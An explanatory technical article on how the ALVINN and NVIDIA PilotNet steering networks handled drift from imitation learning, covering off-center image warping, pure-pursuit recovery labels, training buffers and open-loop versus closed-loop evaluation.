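# How ALVINN and PilotNet used off-center images to prepare for their own drift

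## Why does a network trained on good driving drift off the road?

ALVINN and PilotNet are neural networks that steer a vehicle along a road using camera images. Carnegie Mellon University started work on ALVINN in the late 1980s, and the chip maker NVIDIA began PilotNet in 2015. Both do lane following, which is keeping the vehicle in its lane while a person or other software handles speed, route and turns at junctions. Both were trained mostly by imitation learning. A person drives while a computer records each camera image with the person's steering, and training then adjusts the network until it reproduces that steering on the same images.

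The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats behavior cloning, the simplest version of this, as ordinary supervised learning. You collect demonstrations, choose a network and a measure of error, and minimize the error. None of these steps takes into account where the car ends up. For PilotNet, the error was the squared difference between the network's steering command and the target command, averaged over the training images.

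Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) as a doctoral student to drive the Navlab, a Chevy van fitted with a video camera, a laser rangefinder and several computers. *ALVINN* describes the original network, which took in a 30 by 32 pixel video image and a coarse range image, and had 45 output units in a row, each representing a different sharpness of turn. This network learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road scenes and drove the van along a 400-meter path through the woods on campus at half a meter per second. Only later did ALVINN networks learn by imitating a human driver. *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992) reports that a network trained on two miles of highway drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

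A small NVIDIA group in Holmdel, New Jersey, started PilotNet under the name DAVE-2. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with about 250,000 adjustable parameters that drove a Lincoln MKZ. The network took an image from one forward-facing camera and output 1/r, where r is the turning radius in meters, so zero meant straight ahead. By March 2016, the group had about 72 hours of recorded human driving. Later versions output a path for the car to follow instead of a steering command, and *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best of them drove about 500 km on highways between human takeovers.

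### How a small error feeds itself

People drive near the middle of the lane, so nearly every training image shows the road from that position and is paired with steering that keeps the car there.

Once the trained network is driving, it will at some moment steer slightly too far to the left. The next image then shows the road a little to the right of its usual place and at a slight angle. This is an off-center view, an image of the road from a position or heading that differs from the lane's center or direction. The network still produces a command, but it was trained on few or no images like this one. The command might correct the error. It might also fail to correct it or turn the car further left, and then the next image will be even less like the training images.

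The initial error does little harm on its own. Human drivers make errors like it all the time and correct them. Trouble starts when the correction is missing, and the arithmetic is unforgiving even for tiny errors. Take a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) whose heading is off by 0.2 degrees:

25 m/s × sin(0.2°) ≈ 0.087 m/s

The car drifts 8.7 cm sideways every second, so after seven seconds it is about 0.6 m from where it should be. NVIDIA's 2020 report gives 20 cm as the typical standard deviation of human drivers around the lane center, which puts the car three standard deviations out. If human offsets followed a bell curve, roughly one training image in 400 would come from at least that far out. After eleven and a half seconds the car is a meter off, the distance at which NVIDIA's 2016 simulator counted a failure and put the car back in its lane.

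This example holds the heading error fixed. A persistent steering error is worse because it makes the heading error grow. If a car should go straight but instead follows a circle of radius r, it is off by about s²/(2r) after a distance s. Over the same seven seconds, or 175 m, a radius of 25 km is enough to produce the same 0.6 m offset. In PilotNet's units, that is an output of 0.00004 instead of the correct zero. After fourteen seconds, the offset has quadrupled to about 2.4 m.

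There is some reason to doubt the 20 cm figure. The same report gives human drivers a "precision" score of 66%, which implies a root-mean-square distance of 34 cm from the lane center. If so, 0.6 m is less than twice the typical deviation, and ordinary human driving would include a fair number of views from that far off center. Even so, both NVIDIA papers describe human data alone as inadequate. The 2016 paper says that without examples of recovery the car will "slowly drift off the road", and the 2020 report says that early networks had trouble predicting the right path once the car had left the center.

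The group also saw similar drift outdoors. Before they had a car they could control by computer, they used a network to steer a Husky, a small wheeled robot, along a bicycle path. The training data already included views shifted sideways, but the Husky drifted off the path after a few tens of meters. The team suspected that the network could recover from a shift but not from pointing the wrong way. After they added rotated views to the training data, the Husky stayed on the path.

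A network can drift even when the vehicle is easy to control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with time even when the system it controls is stable. It attributes this growth to feedback between the system and the imperfect imitator.

### Why a low error on recordings is weak evidence

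In closed loop, the network's commands move the vehicle and so determine its next inputs. In open loop, the inputs are fixed recordings of a human driving. The test compares each of the network's commands with what the human did, and the next image comes from wherever the human drove next, however bad the command was. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop tests therefore cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover.

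The standard way to test a trained network is on data held back from training. For a driving network, those held-back images were also recorded while a human drove near the middle of the lane, so a low error on them shows only that the network imitates well from good positions.

Average error on held-back images can be misleading even when it is low. Suppose two networks are off by the same small amount on every image, but one alternates between erring left and right while the other always errs left. Their average error is the same, but in a car the first wobbles around the lane center and the second leaves the lane if nothing corrects it.

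In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks in a driving simulator, varying the training data, architecture and training procedure. They compared each network's steering error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed when it drove. With a single forward camera and an undisturbed driver, the correlation was only 0.39 in absolute value. Adding views from off the expert's line, taken by two cameras that faced 30 degrees to either side, raised it to 0.77. They had dropped the worse half of the models before computing both figures, which tends to weaken any correlation.

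They also make the wobble-versus-bias argument, but their own data supported it less well. An error score that added up mistakes over successive frames should catch a steady bias, yet it predicted driving no better than plain absolute error did. In their most striking comparison, two networks had similar error, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The crashes typically came from mistimed or misdirected turns, so slow drift is only one of the reasons a network with a good open-loop score can drive badly.

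Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than older ones. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results across two benchmarks in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* The distance between planned and human paths had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving score, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven methods. The score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that judges a four-second plan on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and making progress, reached 0.90 with eight methods. Both samples are tiny, but open-loop testing still has some value.

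There is still a large gap between planning a turn well and driving it. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models whose plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns. When the models had to drive turns in closed-loop simulators, they passed 9–68%, depending on the model and the simulator. One measurement isolates the effect of position. When a model named garage planned from the places where the human driver had been, its plan left a one-meter corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames inside a junction. When it drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12%.

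Such models now have much less trouble with plain lane following. On one of the simulators, four of the six models that Gao and colleagues compared on this point completed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns. Most current models steer back after they drift on a straight road. ALVINN and PilotNet had to learn to do this, and human driving near the lane center gave them few examples of it.

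### Changes the car causes and changes it meets

A self-induced input shift occurs when a system's own actions make its operating inputs differ from its training inputs. Textbooks classify it as "covariate shift", a broader term for any change in the inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named the general phenomenon in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They discuss it mainly in content recommendation, where the items a system displays can change users' tastes or drive some users away, which changes the data the system receives next.

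Rain, low sun, or a new type of road can also make the images a network receives while driving differ from its training images. The network's own steering is the cause if the unfamiliar images would not have appeared with a good human driver at the wheel on the same day; otherwise, the cause is external.

PilotNet faced external changes at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. The team had tuned the car on data from the demonstration course during a rainy spell, and it drove worse when the sun came out. Shortly before the opening, the fencing and banners around the course also changed, and the car failed to stay in its lane. A human driver would have seen the same sun and banners. Retraining on site with new recordings solved the problem.

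In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes an ALVINN network that learned to follow a poorly defined dirt road with a distinct ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. The network relied on the position of the ditch because the road itself was so hard to make out.

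The ditch case also shows how the two kinds of change combine. The reversed ditch was an external change. It set off swerving that put the van in odd positions, so the network's own steering caused the views from those positions. In practice, an external change will often cause the initial error, and the feedback loop will make it larger.

The distinction still matters for anyone preparing a training set. Nobody can list everything that might appear beside a road. But a car that strays within its lane can only be too far to one side, pointed the wrong way, or both, so a designer can use geometry to predict roughly what the camera will record.

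### Pomerleau's two problems

Pomerleau trained the original network on computer-drawn scenes that showed the road from many positions and angles, so it had examples of being off center. But in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he recalls that a network trained on scenes with gentler curves than the test road performed poorly at a sharp bend, and that multi-lane or off-road scenes would have needed a prohibitively complex image generator. So he switched to training "on the fly". A person drove the Navlab at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network trained on each new camera image, with the person's current steering direction as the target.

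This brought in real roads and removed the off-center views. Pomerleau saw two problems with it.

- **No examples of recovery.** The person keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the network never receives an image from which it would have to steer back. When it drives by itself it will sometimes stray, and then it needs exactly that skill.
- **Overlearning of recent images.** If the session ends on a long straight stretch, the network trains on a run of nearly identical images that all call for driving straight ahead. It loses what it had learned about curves and steers straight everywhere.

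He explained that both arise because back-propagation, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, needs examples that represent the whole task, and a few minutes of competent driving represent only part of it. The original ALVINN paper had already warned that live training would have to include examples of recovery, in which the vehicle returns to the road center after a mistake.

Overlearning depends on which human examples the network trains on and in what order, so it would occur even if the network never steered. Choosing and ordering the examples better fixes much of it. PilotNet trained on stored recordings, so NVIDIA could shuffle the images and include extra ones from curves. The lack of recovery examples is harder to fix. Shuffling cannot produce an image from a place the car never went, and more hours with a careful driver add mostly more views from the middle of the lane.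 Someone has to drive off center on purpose or generate the views artificially, and Pomerleau chose the second method.

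## How did ALVINN turn one road image into fifteen?

Pomerleau used software to alter each camera image to show the road from fourteen other positions, then trained the network on all fifteen versions. The van's onboard computers did this while somebody drove, so both the network and the image processing had to need little computation. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), gives the fullest account.

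### A network with 4,000 connections

ALVINN's first network, which learned from computer-drawn roads, had 1,217 inputs. The camera supplied 960 of them, one per pixel, and the laser rangefinder supplied 256. The last input indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and an extra output unit produced that signal for the next image. The network had 29 hidden units between its inputs and outputs. Each hidden unit combined all the inputs into one number and passed it to every output.

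Much of this turned out to be unnecessary. When Pomerleau replaced the rangefinder image with a constant one that showed no obstacles, the van drove no worse. He later dropped the rangefinder and the brightness signal from the road-following network. Another reason he gives for the smaller design is that the Navlab had lost its onboard supercomputer by then.

The network in the thesis has 960 inputs, 4 hidden units (5 in a slightly earlier version) and 30 outputs. That makes 3,960 connections, compared with about 36,600 in the original. Pomerleau tried up to 70 hidden units and a second hidden layer, but neither change significantly improved the driving. With fewer than four hidden units the network was less accurate, especially on multi-lane highways, where it has to detect thin painted lines.

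The camera produced images of 480 by 512 pixels. To shrink one to 30 by 32, the software divided it into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, picked about 3% of the pixels in each block at random (seven or eight out of 256) and averaged them. It then stretched the contrast, so that the darkest 5% of pixels became −1, the brightest 5% became +1 and the rest fell in between. For color images, Pomerleau first combined the red, green and blue values of each pixel into a single number:

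B/255 + B/(R + G + B)

Pavement is strong in blue, while grass, dirt and yellow lines are weak in it. In a shadow, the amount of blue (the first term) falls, but blue's share of the light (the second term) rises, partly because the light there comes from the sky. The two changes roughly cancel, and most of the shadow disappears. When Pomerleau gave a larger network the raw colors instead, it learned a similar formula but took six times as long to train.

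The 30 output units form a row from sharp left to sharp right. The training target was a "hill" of activity centered on the correct steering direction, and the target value for unit i was

xᵢ = e^(−dᵢ²/10)

where dᵢ is the distance, in units, from unit i to the correct direction. To steer, the software fitted a hill of the same shape to the network's outputs and used the position of its peak, which could lie between two units.

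This scheme suits a training set full of slightly shifted copies of the same scene, because a small sideways movement of the road in the image requires only a small change in the outputs. If the target were a single active unit, the same movement could require one unit to switch off and its neighbor to switch on. Pomerleau compared the schemes on 66 images from a different stretch of the training road. Networks trained to activate a single unit had 34% more steering error than those trained on hills, and networks with only one output, whose level represented the steering direction, had 59% more.

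### Six hours to draw 1,200 roads

Pomerleau initially believed that only artificial images could provide enough variety. Real images would have to cover many roads and lighting conditions, and changing the camera's angle on the van would mean collecting them all again. He also wanted to test the idea in simulation first because there was skepticism about whether neural networks could guide a robot at all.

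His generator drew a stretch of road as seen from above, then used a model of the camera to project it into an image. Nearly 200 parameters controlled the result, including the road's width and curvature, the direction of shadows, and the spots where bright light saturates the camera. The vehicle's distance from the road center and the road's direction were also parameters, so the generator could produce off-center views as easily as centered ones. Because the program had the road's exact position, it could also calculate the correct steering. For the first network, the correct steering was the curve that would bring the van to the road center 7 meters ahead.

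Drawing the 1,200 images took about six hours on a Sun-4 workstation. Training took 30 to 40 passes through the set, which added another 45 minutes on the Warp, the supercomputer the Navlab then carried. On newly drawn images, the network's steering was within two output units of the correct answer about 90% of the time. The generator also had an interactive mode that scrolled the view in response to the network's steering. In this mode, the network drove for many miles without leaving the simulated road.

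Pomerleau ran into trouble with sharp bends on a real road. A simulated drive can reveal that problem only if the simulated road has sharper curves than the training images. The image generator could vary the van's position freely, but everything else in its images came from one programmer's model of a road.

### Why the driver did not swerve

Training on live images used real roads, but its weakness was that the driver kept to the middle of them. Pomerleau had originally hoped to get around this by training a network on drawn roads before it learned from live driving. When he developed live training, he first considered having the driver swerve on purpose so that the network could learn from how the person steered back to the center.

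Pomerleau rejected the idea of having the driver swerve on purpose to show the network how to recover, because the network would also learn to copy the swerve and leave the road. Someone could prevent this by switching learning off at the start of every swerve and on again for the return, but Pomerleau wanted to avoid so much manual work. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances before the network learned to recover in general, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

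Pomerleau's objections to real swerves concerned labor, time and risk, not the quality of the data. A swerve provides an actual image and an actual human correction, both of which software can only approximate. The objections would matter less on a closed track with plenty of time, but they ruled out swerving for a van that was supposed to learn a new road in a few minutes of ordinary driving.

### How the flat-ground warp works

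Pomerleau's alternative was a flat-ground warp, which moves the pixels of a real image as if everything below the horizon lay on a flat plane. He knew the camera's position and angle relative to the ground, so he could calculate which spot on the ground each pixel showed. To make an off-center view, he chose a perturbation, meaning a sideways shift and a rotation of the van, and the software then did the following:

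1. It took a pixel in the new image, which was still empty, and found the point where that pixel's line of sight from the imagined camera position meets the ground.
2. It calculated where that ground point appears in the real image.
3. It copied the value found there into the new pixel.
4. It repeated this for the rest of the new image.

The procedure works backward from the new image to the old one because moving the old pixels to their new positions would make some overlap and leave gaps between others.

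The size of the movement follows from simple perspective. Suppose the camera is level and sits at height h above flat ground. Measure a pixel's position as u columns to the right of the image center and v rows below the horizon, and let f be the focal length in pixels. A point on the ground at distance Z ahead of the camera and X to its right appears at

u = f·X/Z and v = f·h/Z

The second equation means that each row of the image shows ground at one particular distance, Z = f·h/v. Now move the camera a distance s to the right. The point is just as far ahead as before, so it stays on the same row. It is now only X − s to the right of the camera, so its new column is

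u′ = f·(X − s)/Z = u − f·s/Z = u − s·v/h

The focal length cancels out. A sideways shift of s moves a pixel by s·v/h columns, which is zero at the horizon and grows steadily toward the bottom of the image. The edges of a straight road therefore pivot around the point on the horizon where they meet. Tilting the camera down by an angle φ multiplies this movement by cos φ, which reduces it by only 1.5% at 10 degrees. If the pixels are not square, the movement is also multiplied by a constant.

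Turning the camera to the right by a small angle θ, in radians, moves pixels near the middle of the image to the left by about f·θ columns. With the 42-degree field of view that Pomerleau gives for the Navlab's camera in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, pixels at the left and right edges move about 15% farther. These movements don't depend on how far away the objects are, so a view that differs only by the camera's rotation would be correct even on hilly ground, whereas the sideways shift relies on the ground being flat.

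As an example, suppose a 32-column image has that field of view, so f ≈ 41.7, and the camera is 2 m above the ground. We want the view from 0.5 m further right. We'll work through one pixel of the new image, 3 columns right of center and 12 rows below the horizon.

- Its line of sight meets the ground 41.7 × 2/12 ≈ 7 m ahead and 3 × 2/12 = 0.5 m to the right of the imagined camera.
- That point is 1 m to the right of the real camera, so in the real image it appears in column 1 × 12/2 = 6, on the same row.
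- The software copies the value from column 6 to column 3.

The rule gives the same answer, 0.5 × 12/2 = 3 columns. The shift moves pixels by one column at four rows below the horizon and by six columns at 24 rows below. A one-degree rotation moves pixels in the middle of the image by about 0.7 columns on every row. The shift and the rotation therefore move pixels by similar amounts near the horizon, but near the bottom of the image the shift moves them about eight times as far.

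A network needs examples of both shifted and rotated views because they change the image differently. On a straight road, a shifted view leaves the point where the road's edges appear to meet in the same place, while a heading error moves it sideways. A network trained only on shifted views will not have seen that point move, which would explain why NVIDIA's Husky also needed rotated views.

The example also roughly matches the real van. Pomerleau reports that a 0.6 m shift moved the road about a third of the way across the bottom of the image. In the example, if the horizon lies along the top edge of the 30-row image, the same shift moves the bottom row by 0.6 × 30/2 = 9 columns out of 32, or a little over a quarter of the width. The Navlab's camera was probably mounted somewhat lower than the example's 2 m or pointed further down.

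Some pixels in the new image have no source in the original. In the example, the six rightmost pixels 24 rows below the horizon show ground outside the real camera's view. Pomerleau had to guess their values, and his first method misled the network. He also treated the road as flat, because he judged ordinary hills and dips too small to matter. Obstacles that rise abruptly from the road needed a more sophisticated method.

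A warped small image took no longer to produce than an ordinary one. The software already had to sample the 480 by 512 camera image to shrink it to 30 by 32, so making an off-center view only meant sampling different pixels. For any given perturbation, those pixels are in the same places whatever the image shows, which let Pomerleau calculate their locations in advance and store them.

### A training cycle every 2.5 seconds

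In the thesis version, each training cycle went as follows:

1. The software captured a camera image and noted the direction in which the person was steering.
2. It chose 14 perturbations at random and calculated a recovery label for each, which is the steering direction that would lead back to the road center. If a label called for a sharper turn than the network's outputs could represent, usually one with a 30 m radius, the software discarded that perturbation and drew another.
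3. It made the 14 off-center views and paired each with its label. The unaltered image, paired with the person's own steering, was the fifteenth example.
4. It put the 15 new examples into a buffer, a stored set of 200, and removed 15 old ones.
5. It ran all 200 examples through the network once and adjusted the weights by back-propagation.

The check in step 2 removed extreme cases, such as a van far off to one side and heading further away. Pomerleau reasoned that such a small network should use its capacity for plausible situations. In an earlier, simpler version, he shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in equal steps, without rotating it.

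A cycle took about 2.5 seconds on three Sun workstations. One captured and processed the images, another ran the network, and the third communicated with the vehicle's controller and displayed the system's state. Training took about 100 cycles, or roughly four minutes of driving. In the earlier Pomerleau paper, a single Sun-4 completed only about 50 cycles during the five-minute drive. Batavia, Pomerleau and Thorpe reported in *Applying Advanced Learning Algorithms to ALVINN* (1996) that the driving time was down to about two minutes. They attributed part of the remaining time to back-propagation and tested three other training algorithms against it.

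One hundred cycles provide only 100 camera images, but the warp turns them into 1,500 examples. The buffer lets the network train on most of these repeatedly, for a total of 20,000 presentations. Training on drawn roads had required 36,000 to 48,000 presentations, after six hours of image generation.

### Which examples to throw away

Pomerleau used the buffer to reduce overlearning, the second of his two problems. Off-center views also help with this, because they provide examples of steering left and right even on a long straight road. But the views made from one image all show the same piece of road, so Pomerleau wanted the network to keep training on older images as well. How well this worked depended on which 15 examples the software removed in each cycle, and he tried several rules for choosing them.

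The simplest way to make room for new examples was to remove the oldest ones. With 15 of its 200 examples replaced every 2.5 seconds, the buffer holds the last 33 seconds of driving, or about 75 m of road at 5 miles per hour. During a long right-hand bend, right turns replace all the other examples in the buffer.

Removing examples at random is somewhat better, because a few old ones stay in the buffer. Each example has a 92.5% chance of staying through a cycle, so only about 15% of the earlier examples remain after a minute on a monotonous road. Pomerleau found that the buffer still became biased.

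He then tried removing the examples on which the network made the smallest errors, so that it would keep practicing the difficult ones. This failed because human drivers make mistakes. If the driver's attention lapsed and the van briefly headed the wrong way, the network had trouble reproducing the wrong steering, so its error stayed high and the example stayed in the buffer until the network learned the mistake. A single lapse could also do more damage than in ordinary training, because the software calculated the labels of the 14 off-center views from the same human steering.

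Pomerleau considered removing the examples with the largest errors too, but a large error can also mean that an image is new and its label is correct. Instead, he gave every example some chance of random removal. In one version, he removed the ten examples with the smallest errors and five others at random. This guaranteed that bad examples would eventually be removed, but at five random removals per cycle from a buffer of 200, a bad example would last about 40 cycles on average, in a training session of about 50.

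Pomerleau judged that this combination worked reasonably well, but he replaced it with a more direct rule based on steering direction. In the thesis version, the software removed the example whose removal would bring the buffer's average steering direction closest to straight ahead. If the buffer contained too many right turns, a new left turn replaced one of them. If the average was already straight, the new example replaced an old one with similar steering, which was the only rule Pomerleau had used earlier. The balancing rule builds in the assumption that a road turns left about as often as right in the long run, which the network would otherwise have to learn from a few minutes of driving.

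Balancing the average would not be enough to keep turns in the buffer, because 200 straight-ahead examples have the same average as 100 left turns and 100 right turns. Matching similar directions keeps the turns there once the average is straight. But steering direction doesn't fully describe an example. A gentle left-hand bend and a straight road seen from too far right can both call for the same slight left turn, so on a long straight road, off-center views could gradually replace real images of bends. The rule also depended heavily on the recovery labels, since a formula supplied the steering direction for 14 of every 15 examples that entered the buffer.

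## What steering command belongs to a view nobody drove?

A warped image shows the road from a position the van was never in, so no human steering command goes with it. The software can't reuse the command the driver gave at the real position. On a straight road that command was "straight ahead", and a network that learned to steer straight ahead from a shifted view would keep the van half a meter off center. If it learned to do the same from a rotated view, it would drive off the road.

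The recovery label therefore has to come from a model of driving, a rule that calculates what a competent driver would do from the imagined position. Pomerleau considered this rule as important as the image warp. Neither contains information about lane markings or road edges, so he could use the same formulas on a dirt track and a highway.

### Steering toward a point ahead

Pomerleau's rule was pure pursuit, in which a vehicle steers along an arc to a target point some distance ahead. Coulter (1992), in *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm*, traces the method to the Terragator, a six-wheeled outdoor robot that Carnegie Mellon used in the early 1980s. He compares it to the way people drive, looking at a spot down the road and heading for it.

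The labels for ALVINN's computer-drawn roads were based on a similar target at the road center, but a real camera image does not directly give the center's position. Pomerleau instead assumed that the driver's current steering, if held for a certain distance, would take the van to the center of the road, and he used that point as the target.

The calculation uses these quantities:

- l is the lookahead distance, which is how far ahead the target lies.
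- rₚ is the radius of the arc along which the person is steering.
- dₚ is how far the target lies to the side of the van's straight-ahead line at the real position.
- s and θ are the sideways shift and the rotation of the imagined position. Both are positive if they take the van away from the side on which the target lies.
- d is how far the target lies to the side at the imagined position.
- r is the radius of the arc from the imagined position to the target, and this is the label.

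The software calculates dₚ first, then d, then r:

dₚ = rₚ − √(rₚ² − l²)

d = cos θ · (dₚ + s + l·tan θ)

r = (l² + d²)/(2d)

The last formula comes from Pythagoras's theorem. The center of the arc lies a distance r to the side of the van, and the target lies l ahead and d to the side, so r² = l² + (r − d)². The first formula is the same equation solved for the sideways distance. The middle one adds the sideways offsets caused by the bend in the road, the van's shift, and its rotation. If d is zero, the label is "straight ahead", and if d is negative, the arc turns toward the other side. With no shift or rotation, r equals rₚ, so the rule gives the driver's command for the unaltered image.

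For small errors, and with θ in radians, the three formulas reduce to one:

1/r ≈ 1/rₚ + 2s/l² + 2θ/l

The label is the driver's own steering plus one correction for the offset and another for the heading. Both corrections are proportional to the errors they correct, so a network that learns them has learned a simple feedback rule. Any mistake in the driver's steering carries over in full to the label. If the driver habitually keeps a little to the right, every label steers the car back to that line instead of the true center.

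### What the rule gives at 5 and 55 miles per hour

Pomerleau set the lookahead distance by trial. Between 5 and 55 miles per hour, driving was accurate and stable when the lookahead distance equaled how far the vehicle would travel in 2–3 seconds. That is 4.5–6.7 m at the lowest speed and 49–74 m at the highest.

Coulter explains that with a long lookahead, the vehicle returns to its path gradually and oscillates less, but it follows winding paths less closely because one arc can't match several bends. The exact lookahead distance may not be critical. Coulter found that some parts of his group's tracking code had been using 18 m and others 4.5 m. The vehicle had still followed most paths acceptably for about three months, although it occasionally lost one completely.

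As an example, take the Navlab at 5 miles per hour on a straight road, with a lookahead of 2.5 seconds, or 5.6 m. For a view from 0.6 m off center, the largest shift Pomerleau used, d is 0.6 m and

r = (5.6² + 0.6²)/(2 × 0.6) ≈ 26 m

Now turn the van 6 degrees further away from the center, which was his largest rotation:

d = cos 6° × (0.6 + 5.6 × tan 6°) ≈ 1.18 m

r = (5.6² + 1.18²)/(2 × 1.18) ≈ 14 m

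The formula is slightly inexact here because the target is no longer exactly l ahead after a rotation. Exact geometry gives 13.4 m instead of 13.9 m.

The same calculation for other views, and for 55 miles per hour, gives the following turning radii:

| Imagined position | 5 mph (l = 5.6 m) | 55 mph (l = 61.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m off center, parallel to the road | 26 m | 3,100 m |
| On the center, pointing 6° away | 27 m | 300 m |
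| 0.6 m off center, pointing 6° further away | 14 m | 270 m |
| 0.6 m off center, pointing 6° back toward the center | 1,400 m | 330 m, turning the other way |

At 5 miles per hour, the largest shift and the largest rotation need almost the same amount of correction. If those corrections are in opposite directions, they nearly cancel, because a van that is off center but already heading back needs hardly any steering. At 55 miles per hour, the heading matters far more than the offset. The van in the last row would cross the center long before it reached the target, so it has to turn away from the center to avoid overshooting.

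ALVINN would have discarded the view that called for a turn with a 14 m radius. Pomerleau writes in *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving* that the outputs could usually represent turns no sharper than a 20 m radius. At 5 miles per hour on a straight road, the software would have rejected about one in ten random views with this limit. With the 30 m limit in his thesis, it would have rejected about three in ten, including the view from 0.6 m off center with no rotation.

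The limit makes no difference at highway speed, where the problem is instead that the corrections are very small. ALVINN's output units were evenly spaced in curvature (1/r). On the 20 m scale, a 0.6 m shift moves the correct answer by about 11 units at 5 miles per hour, but by less than a tenth of a unit at 55. The network could represent such a small correction only by placing the peak of its output hill between two units. Pomerleau wrote "usually," so he may have used a finer scale for highways.

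### How closely the rule matches human steering

One of every fifteen examples had a real human command, so it would help if the calculated labels on the others resembled human corrections. Pomerleau checked this against published measurements. In *A Systematic Study of Driver Steering Behaviour*, Reid, Solowka and Billing (1981) recorded people steering along a winding road and around obstacles in a driving simulator, with some trials in a real car. They found that one linear model, in which the response is proportional to the error, could represent all the responses they measured. Pure pursuit is also nearly linear for small errors.

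The comparison uses a speed of 50 km/h and a lookahead of 2.3 seconds. The last column lists the results of Pomerleau's printed formula for those values.

| Error | Radius people used | Pomerleau's figure for the rule | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m to the side | 511–1,194 m | 594 m | 511 m |
| 1° heading error | 719–970 m | 945 m | 915 m |

Pomerleau's figures don't quite follow from his formula. Rounding can't explain the difference, because 594 m would need a lookahead of about 2.5 seconds and 945 m about 2.4 seconds. The difference is small, but it moves the correction for a 1 m offset from inside the human range to the sharpest end of that range.

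The match is also sensitive to the lookahead. At this speed, the formula puts both corrections within the human range only if the lookahead is between about 2.3 and 2.4 seconds. At 2 seconds, the rule turns back from a 1 m offset along a 386 m radius, which is sharper than any of the drivers turned. At 3 seconds, it corrects a 1-degree heading error along a radius of about 1,190 m, which is gentler than any of them. Lookaheads of 2–3 seconds worked for ALVINN, so apparently the labels didn't have to match human corrections closely for the van to drive well.

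### PilotNet's two-second rule

The first version of PilotNet used a rule that sounds much like Pomerleau's. In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues paired each off-center view with the steering command that would return the car to "the desired location and orientation in two seconds".

PilotNet's steering label was 1/r, where r is the turning radius, because a turning radius describes the car's motion, not the position of its steering wheel. Two cars with different wheelbases need different wheel angles to drive the same arc, but the same value of 1/r describes both turns. The radius becomes infinite on a straight road, whereas 1/r passes smoothly through zero from left turns (negative) to right turns (positive).

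NVIDIA's paper gives no formula for the label, and several would fit its description. ALVINN's rule requires only that the van reach a certain point, whatever its heading. NVIDIA's rule also requires the right heading, and a single arc can't restore both position and heading unless the car already points back toward the lane at a suitable angle.

Suppose a car at 25 m/s is half a meter to the right of the lane center and parallel to the lane. In two seconds it travels 50 m. It could return in at least three ways, each with a different initial command (ignoring the sign):

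- **One arc to the center.** The command is 0.0004, a radius of 2,500 m. The car reaches the center at an angle of about 1.1 degrees and is still moving sideways at half a meter per second.
- **Two equal arcs, first toward the center and then back to straighten out.** The car ends up in the right place with the right heading, but the first arc has to be twice as sharp, at 0.0008.
- **A smooth curve that starts and ends parallel to the lane.** If the curve is a cubic polynomial, the initial command is 0.0012.

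The network gave one command per image, so the label could contain only the start of the maneuver. That label could differ by a factor of three depending on the curve NVIDIA chose. The car would not have completed the planned maneuver anyway, because the system ran at 30 frames per second and a new command replaced the old one almost immediately. In practice, the two seconds set how strongly the car corrected, and the actual return could take longer.

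### One image at two speeds

ALVINN's rule and the two-second rule both make the label depend on speed, but neither network received speed as an input. A network trained at 5 miles per hour would have steered far too sharply at 55. Pomerleau largely avoided this problem by having the person drive at about the speed the network would later drive at.

PilotNet could not avoid the effect of speed so easily, because NVIDIA trained one network on highways, local roads and residential streets. Under the single-arc version of the rule, a half-meter offset requires a command of 0.0004 at 25 m/s but 0.0025 at 10 m/s, more than six times as much. The network may have been able to infer the likely speed from the road's appearance. But if two images looked alike and came from cars at different speeds, training on squared error would have pushed the output toward the average of their labels, which is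 too sharp for the faster car and too gentle for the slower one. Traffic adds to the difficulty, since the test car's cruise control could slow it down on a road where the training cars had driven fast.

### From a steering command to a path

NVIDIA later stopped using steering labels. In their 2020 report, Bojarski and colleagues explain that a car's path depends on its geometry and dynamics, the road surface and the road's sideways slope, as well as the steering angle. A car on a road that slopes sideways may need slight steering just to go straight.

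Coulter had described a similar weakness of pure pursuit, which assumes that the vehicle responds perfectly to every requested curvature. Real steering lags, so the vehicle returns to its path more slowly than the calculation predicts. At high speed, a sudden change in the requested curvature can make the rear end skid.

Later versions of PilotNet therefore output a path, and a separate controller steers the car along it. The training label is a line of 100 points, spaced one meter apart along the center of the lane, with coordinates relative to the car. NVIDIA first used the human driver's path as the label, but switched to the lane center after networks learned to exploit traces left by the image synthesis.

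With a path label, an off-center view no longer needs a model of driving. The lane stays where it is when the car moves, so the label is the same line of points measured from the imagined position. If a point lies Z ahead of the real car and X to its right, and the imagined car is shifted s to the right and turned θ to the right, the point's new coordinates are

X′ = (X − s)·cos θ − Z·sin θ

Z′ = (X − s)·sin θ + Z·cos θ

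For a car that is 0.5 m too far right and points 1 degree too far right on a straight road, the first point of the label is about 0.5 m to the left, the point 20 m ahead is 0.85 m to the left, and the point 100 m ahead is 2.2 m to the left. These numbers don't depend on the car, its speed, or a lookahead distance.

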